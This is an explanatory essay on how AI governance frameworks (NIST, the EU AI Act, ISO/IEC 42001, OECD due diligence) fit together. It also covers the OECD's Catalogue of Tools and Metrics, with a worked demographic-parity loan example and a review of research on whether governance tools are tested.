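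The firm cannot carry its own risk rating over from the NIST framework to the EU AI Act. Under the NIST framework, an organisation judges risk in context and revises the judgement as it learns more. The firm might test its software, find little bias and reasonably rate the risk as low. Under the EU AI Act, as Dhiman explains, a system's category depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance. CV screening is on that list regardless of how well the firm's software performs in tests.

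The Act also sets legal requirements for the product. Before selling the software in the EU, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The software must keep logs and allow human oversight, so that a recruiter can step in when a ranking looks wrong. The firm must also give employers the information they need to use the software properly. It may already do some of this voluntarily, and its records can serve as evidence. But adopting a voluntary framework does not fulfil any of these duties, and an authority can act against the firm if it neglects them.

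The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, typically valid for three years with an audit each year, confirms that the firm has a sound system for managing its AI work. It does not solve the problem either, because an auditor could properly certify the firm even though one of its products did not yet comply with the Act. The certificate also does not by itself create the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

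In the United States, the firm's legal position varies from place to place. New York City requires a bias audit for automated hiring tools, and the firm could give the auditor much of the same test data that it uses in Europe. Colorado's original AI law recognised two voluntary frameworks, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence, so a company could cite its use of them to defend itself against a claim. Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. A company that relies on this kind of protection therefore has to check whether the law is still in force.

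If a design fault makes the software wrongly reject a group of older applicants, the firm's NIST and ISO records should help it find the fault and correct the rankings. But those records may contain no plan for helping the people who have already lost a chance at a job. Under due diligence, the firm is also expected to help remedy the harm if it caused or contributed to it, perhaps by having the employer reconsider the applicants or by paying compensation.

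### Objections to mapping

Dhiman argues that the usual tables matching clauses, functions and articles are incomplete and in places misleading, because they suggest that one framework can replace another. They hide differences in legal status, in what each framework governs and in its concept of risk. For example, the EU AI Act governs AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management. Rewording the tables would not remove these differences.

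The OECD's glossary shows that the frameworks define risk differently. In the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, risk means the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, including impacts linked to a company through its business partners. The EU AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the harm must be to public interests or fundamental rights that EU law protects. NIST and ISO 31000 allow for positive consequences as well as negative ones. If the CV software shortens hiring by two weeks and treats a few applicants unfairly, an organisation following NIST can record the faster hiring as an opportunity and the unfairness as a threat. An organisation following the OECD Guidelines would not count the time saved as part of the risk, so the two would assess different things even though both had completed the "assess" step.

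The OECD says that "assess" can refer to a system's trustworthiness, a company's involvement in harm, the risks to the company itself, or all three. A supplier that says it has "assessed the risks" may have looked at only one of these, so a buyer should ask whose risks it considered.

Dhiman still thinks mapping is worthwhile and proposes keeping a single collection of controls and evidence but recording a separate risk verdict for each framework. For the CV software, the firm would store its bias tests once, mark the product as high-risk for the EU, and keep its own measured rating for NIST. The proposal is sensible, but Dhiman developed it by comparing documents, and no field study has yet tested whether it saves companies work.

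In October 2025, Faveri and colleagues wrote that requirements across US states and other countries were difficult to understand because there were no official interoperability tools or regulatory crosswalk (a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another). They also pointed to incompatible risk classification systems, such as those of the EU and Colorado, although Colorado has since replaced its law.

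This criticism needs some qualification, because NIST has published crosswalks between its framework and international standards, and the OECD released its roadmap four months after the article appeared. But matching NIST guidance to an ISO standard does not show whether a company complies with a law. The OECD's roadmap does include laws, but the OECD says that companies should not rely on the Guidance as "a blueprint for compliance". It would help the CV firm more than the crosswalks or the roadmap if a regulator said which records from another framework it would accept.

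Any map between frameworks also needs regular updates, because the EU has changed its timetable, Colorado has changed its law, and NIST is revising its framework. Faveri and colleagues worry that the shift in US policy from "AI safety" to "AI security" could sideline fairness and bias. If a future NIST framework included less guidance on bias, a hiring firm that followed it would have less work to reuse in Europe, even if the names of the four functions stayed the same.

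The OECD responds to concerns about gaps by saying that its due diligence framework fills some of them, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remediation. The roadmap largely supports this. It lists no provision from NIST, the ISO standards or the EU AI Act for the sixth step, remediation, and only seven frameworks have an entry there, compared with 18 for the first step. One of the seven is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, so a company covered by it may have a binding duty to provide a remedy even though the roadmap lists none in the AI Act. The list for the sixth step also omits the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, although the OECD cites that method's section on "Access to Remedies" under the third step.

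OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the OECD for only implying the gaps in other standards. Readers have to notice that NIST is missing from the last table and work out what this means. It would have been clearer to state that companies using the NIST framework alone would have no process for remedy.

The reply also limits the OECD's original argument. If other frameworks offer little on remedy, a company cannot move from one of them to due diligence just by relabelling its records. It has to do additional work before it can save money without lowering protection. Since the Guidance is voluntary, a rejected job applicant cannot force the company to do that work.

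### The online navigation tool

The OECD has planned an interactive tool for comparing frameworks since at least 2023, when its expert group listed it as the last of five tasks. In February 2026, Abelson and Bijelic wrote in The AI Wonk that the tool would appear "later this year", with updates on new frameworks and use cases. The OECD intended it to help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the Guidance, and planned to revise it through consultation and research. This could solve the problem of outdated tables if someone keeps checking the entries. The launch was due by early July 2026, but it is unclear whether the OECD met that date.

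The blog posts by Ségerie and Salter and by Jagadish concern interoperability in reporting, where companies tell governments or the public how they manage risk. A common format like the one Jagadish proposes would let a developer answer similar questions once and help readers compare companies' answers. It would not make the companies' underlying risk assessments equivalent, since each could still use its own definition of risk.

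## The catalogue of tools and metrics

A bank that follows one of these frameworks has to check its loan software for bias but still needs to find a suitable test. The OECD built its Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI to help with such choices. The database grew out of a survey and a method for comparing tools.

### The survey and the comparison framework

The chairs of an OECD expert group described both on The AI Wonk, in the OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI*. The group asked organisations what they were doing to make AI trustworthy and analysed more than 75 responses, which were hard to compare. Some respondents described things that others could reuse, such as software for detecting bias. Others described AI systems they had built for a purpose like fraud prevention, and some only drew attention to reports, with little practical content. The group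 decided to concentrate on the reusable items and sorted these tools into three kinds:

- Technical tools deal with properties of the system such as bias, explainability, robustness and security. Most are software.
- Procedural tools give guidance on running a project or an organisation. Risk-management frameworks belong here, so the NIST AI RMF itself counts as a tool.
- Educational tools inform or train the people who build AI systems, use them or feel their effects.

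To make the tools comparable, the group recorded the same information about each one under seven headings:

| Dimension | Information recorded |
|---|---|
| Description | Name, background and links |
| Origin | Organisation, stakeholder group, region and date of first publication |
| Categorisation | Type of approach and type of tool |
| Scope | Target users, policy areas, geographical reach, software platform and lifecycle stages |
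| Alignment | Relevance to the OECD AI Principles and to the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI |
| Adoption potential | Maturity, upkeep, legal conditions, and the resources and people needed |
| Implementation incentives | Expected benefits and any means of enforcement |

The group tried the framework on four very different tools: LinkedIn's open-source software for reducing bias, an ethics certification programme from the IEEE, a Danish government game that teaches businesses about responsible AI, and a Norwegian scheme, led by trade unions, for governing AI at work. The Norwegian scheme was still at the project stage, so the framework could also fit unfinished tools.

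The chairs wrote that the framework is "not designed to assess the level of quality" of a tool or how complete it is. The OECD repeated this in *From principles to practice*, its page on the report that set out the framework. A bank could use the seven headings to find free bias-detection software for developers, but a sound program and a faulty one could have almost identical entries. Adoption potential is the heading closest to quality, but a tool can be mature and well maintained and still give wrong results.

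Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation, took the opposite approach in a project launched in 2021. It started with tools that companies already had and asked how these could help implement the Principles. The first OECD blog post on the project names the seven companies studied: Amazon Web Services, AXA, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. AXA's case, for example, concerned fairness, and Meta's concerned transparency and explainability.

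The second post, the OECD's *Lessons for businesses and regulators on implementing trustworthy AI*, gives the findings. Companies need full-time staff for AI governance, because people with other urgent work make poor trade-offs. A rough explanation of an algorithm can serve the public better than a precise one full of technical terms. Companies also need sensitive data, such as customers' age or gender, to correct some biases, but there are limits on collecting it. These lessons are plausible, but they come mainly from interviews with companies about their own tools. Neither post gives measurements of whether a tool made a system fairer. The advice to regulators, which includes allowing different approaches and drawing on industry practice, also suits the companies that took part.

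### How the Catalogue works

Anyone can submit a tool, including its maker. On the submission form, the OECD asks for a description of up to 80 words, at least one link and the submitter's relation to the tool. The Secretariat then reviews the submission.

The OECD also collects tools automatically from GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. It selects projects by their number of stars, which users give to projects they like, and forks, which are copies other programmers make to work on. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the cut-off for popularity as the 99th percentile in one passage and the 90th in another, so it is unclear whether the OECD takes roughly the top 1% or the top 10%. ChatGPT labels each project with the relevant principles, purpose, lifecycle stage and target users, and the labels are then reviewed. For metrics, the OECD describes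 a similar search of Papers with Code, a database that links research papers to their software.

Popularity is a convenient filter because it removes thousands of abandoned student projects. But programmers may star a tool because it is easy to install, and a good tool for a small field may never attract many users. People also search by label, so if ChatGPT assigns a data-checking tool to the deployment stage and the reviewer misses the error, the people who need the tool may not find it.

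The OECD invites organisations to update their entries in a biannual review and says it removes any that have not been updated for two years. A tool may be older than the upload date on its entry. TrustLLM, a toolkit for testing language models, appeared in the Catalogue on 12 October 2026, but its developers had presented it at a conference in 2024.

### Recent entries and outside contributions

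Several entries the OECD uploaded in autumn 2026 are for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. TrustedMCP, added on 12 November, is a directory of connectors that use the Model Context Protocol. It grades each connector from A to D on authentication, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and connection safety. A company could use it to avoid a connector with a known security flaw, but the grades don't measure whether the data coming through is accurate.

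The AI System Inventory and Agent Register, from the AI Assurance Institute in Ireland, is a procedural tool in which an organisation keeps one record for each AI system. The record lists the system's purpose and provider, who is accountable for it and a first estimate of its risk class under the EU AI Act. For agents, it also covers how independently they act, which tools they may use and which combinations of tools are risky. For example, an agent that can both read customer files and send emails could leak private data. Such records would help with the traceability that the accountability principle calls for, as long as staff keep them up to date.

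Two partners have added material in bulk. In April 2024, an OECD blog post announced that the Catalogue would include case studies from the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, which the British government had launched in June 2023. Assurance means checking whether a system is trustworthy and demonstrating the result. The case studies describe how organisations in different sectors have done this, in detail that would not fit in an 80-word description.

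In September 2024, the AI Standards Hub began adding standards from its own database to the catalogue. Khullar writes in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the Hub contributes only published standards that focus on AI. It leaves out drafts and standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity and software engineering. Most of the European standards for the EU AI Act are still in development, so a company preparing for the Act should also look in the Hub's full database.

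### A worked example: demographic parity

The AI Bias Auditing Tool, which the OECD added on 4 November 2026, is for beginners. The user uploads a table of decisions and chooses a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and an outcome, such as loan approval. The tool works out the approval rate for each group and then calculates the demographic parity difference with Fairlearn, an open-source software library.

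Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves 300 of the men (60%) and 210 of the women (42%). Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines two measures of the gap:

- The demographic parity difference is the highest approval rate minus the lowest: 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18.
- The demographic parity ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest: 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

Equal rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Here the women's approval rate is 18 percentage points lower than the men's, and the ratio is 0.7. If the bank had approved women at the men's rate, 90 more women would have received loans. The gap is large, and the bank should find out why it exists.

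The two figures do not show whether the bank made the right decisions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Demographic Parity Assessment* says the measure compares outcomes "regardless of underlying differences in qualifications or base rates". If exactly 300 of the men and 210 of the women could repay, and the bank approved all of them and nobody else, it would have made no mistakes, yet the difference would still be 0.18. Some people would call that result fair, while others would object that fewer women could repay because employers underpaid them, and that the bank's decisions add to this injustice. The metric cannot settle the disagreement. Fairlearn explains that using demographic parity as a measure of fairness assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that they accurately represent an unjust one.

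A perfect score can also hide bad decisions. Suppose the bank raises the number of women it approves to 300 by picking them at random. The difference falls to 0 and the ratio rises to 1, but on average only 126 of the 300 women could repay, and the bank refuses 84 women who could. Another metric, equalized odds, reveals the problem by comparing the groups' rates of correct and mistaken approvals. Among applicants who could repay, the bank approves all the men but only 60% of the women, a gap of 0.40. Among those who could not, it approves none of the men but 60% of the women, a gap of 0.60. Fairlearn reports the larger gap, 0.60. But the bank needs to know who could repay to calculate this metric, and it never observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

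The totals can mislead in another way. The original approvals could break down by loan size like this:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Approval rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 280 of 400 | 154 of 220 | 70% |
| Large loans | 20 of 100 | 56 of 280 | 20% |
| All loans | 300 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 60% for men, 42% for women |

Within each loan size, men and women have the same chance of approval. The overall gap arises because more women applied for large loans, which the bank usually refuses. Fairlearn gives a real example from the University of California, Berkeley, where men were more likely than women to be admitted to graduate school in 1973 because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. When researchers looked at the 85 departments separately, they found bias against women in only four and against men in six. The bank may still be at fault if it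 has no good reason for refusing so many large loans. Splitting the data into smaller groups also produces more gaps by chance.

Many tools would label the bank's ratio of 0.70 unfair because it is below 0.80. This threshold, the "four-fifths rule", comes from 1978 US guidelines on selecting employees. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, but not proof of illegal discrimination. Fairlearn says that the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law, so it should not be used to decide whether the bank's loans are fair.

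The rule's legal basis has also weakened. In 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines violate the Constitution. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency behind them, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Software with the 80% threshold built in may therefore soon be applying withdrawn guidance. The employment law itself, including its ban on practices with an unjustified disparate impact, remains in force, as the National Law Review points out.

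A beginner would learn little of this from the Catalogue. The OECD's description of statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, is the abstract of a research paper. The Catalogue also lists a related metric that compares a group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances. In the loan example, women account for 59% of the rejections and 41% of the acceptances. Those figures are also correct, but they measure women's share of each outcome, not the approval rate for women.

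### What a listing proves

The OECD's two statements about vetting seem to conflict. In explaining how the Catalogue works, the OECD says that the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". In a disclaimer at the bottom of the same page, it says that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

These statements are compatible if the Secretariat checks only the catalogue entry and nobody at the OECD checks the tool itself. For the AI Bias Auditing Tool, the Secretariat might confirm that the link works and that the description matches the software, but it would not run the software on data with a known bias to check the result. The wording fits this reading, since the OECD says that it vets "submissions" but not "tools and metrics". The comparison framework also fits, since it leaves out quality. In *Well-intentioned debiasing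 methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Andrews reports that Karine Perset of the OECD also said the organisation cannot vet every tool.

However, the OECD does not explain the distinction. It promises on its submission form that "your submission will be vetted", which a visitor could easily take to mean that someone has tested the tool. The check for objectivity also seems light. The OECD's entry for *FairNow*, a commercial product, describes it as an organisation's "AI governance command center" and "a source of truth", which reads like the company's advertising.

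Read narrowly, a listing is evidence that the tool existed when the OECD added it, that it had some connection to trustworthy AI, and that the Secretariat reviewed the entry. It doesn't show that the tool works, and it shows even less about a system built with the tool. The bank could run the bias audit, find a difference of 0.18, change nothing, and truthfully advertise that it uses a tool from the OECD's Catalogue. A customer or regulator would need to ask what the audit found and what the bank did about it.

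### Research on the quality of tools

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, published an early warning about the quality of AI governance tools in December 2023, the same year the OECD launched the Catalogue. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed tools from governments and international organisations and found that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised. Kate Kaye said in an interview, *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), that the percentage was based on 18 tools, which means that seven included one of the criticised methods.

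This figure applies to the 18 tools, not to the Catalogue's entries. The tools included official guidance and software from countries such as Canada, Ghana and Singapore. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tool Types and Features Chart* (2023) lists the whole Catalogue as a single tool of the type "catalog". Kaye and Dixon looked at its contents separately and found nine items that used a method called SHAP, three that used LIME and three that used the four-fifths rule. These total 15, the number Andrews reports, though Kaye and Dixon elsewhere say "at least 12". The Catalogue held many other items, so the share that was faulty can't be worked out from these counts.

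SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining an AI system's output. SHAP adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among the players in a co-operative game. It treats the facts about a case as players and gives each a share of the prediction. For example, in a model that predicts California house prices, a district's median income contributes +0.92 to the output and the age of its houses contributes −0.22. LIME makes small random changes to a single case and fits a simple model to the results.

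Both methods can mislead when the system is complex, because they approximate it with something simpler. LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs on the same case. SHAP's results depend on which facts the analyst includes. A survey of data scientists who used SHAP-based tools found that many could not correctly describe what SHAP values meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular, which is a reason to be cautious about selecting GitHub projects by stars.

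In the 38% figure, a document that only mentioned SHAP counted the same as software that depended on it. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that experts disagree about how well the methods work, and some researchers who warn about SHAP still find it useful for understanding parts of a model. The study shows that governments were recommending disputed methods, often with too little guidance on when to use them, but it did not measure how many people were harmed as a result.

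Both critics belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Andrews reports that Dixon helped to create the Catalogue. They proposed that the OECD extend its comparison framework to cover evidence of a tool's validity, user reviews, the handling of users' data, and funding or other conflicts of interest. The entry for the AI Bias Auditing Tool could then show who funded the tool and whether anyone had checked its results.

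Perset told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the report's concerns. She said the OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool, and that it took feedback on methods such as SHAP and LIME. The OECD's explanation of how the Catalogue works does not describe such a reporting system, although metric entries have a link for modifying them. The disclaimer was still in place in November 2026.

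Later studies found that few developers test their tools. RAND Europe, a research institute, examined tools from the United Kingdom and the United States for the British government in 2024. Its researchers summarised the work on The AI Wonk in the OECD's *Circle of trust*, which counts over 200 tools, 70% of them American and 28% British. RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* counts over 230. Both versions report limited evidence of formal assessment, and both call for making it part of developing and using the tools. Unassessed tools may still work, but buyers have little evidence beyond the makers' claims.

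*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools from the research literature and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. The standard was low, since even a hypothetical case study counted. Most of the tools were for designers and developers working on data and models. Far fewer were for organisational leaders, users or the people a system affects, and few helped with deciding early on whether to use AI at all. The sample did not come from the Catalogue, so the percentage may differ there.

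Kaye (2025) returned to the subject in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, which compares how organisations applied government tools in Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concluded that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some faults may appear only in real use. *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile* introduces conversations that the World Privacy Forum recorded with users in those two countries.

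Users can already submit this kind of evidence to the Catalogue as a "use case" about their experience, which the OECD links to the tool. A bank that found the approval gap in the example could report whether the auditing tool helped trace the cause. Such reports would be more useful if they included failures, but a company promoting its own product has little reason to submit those.
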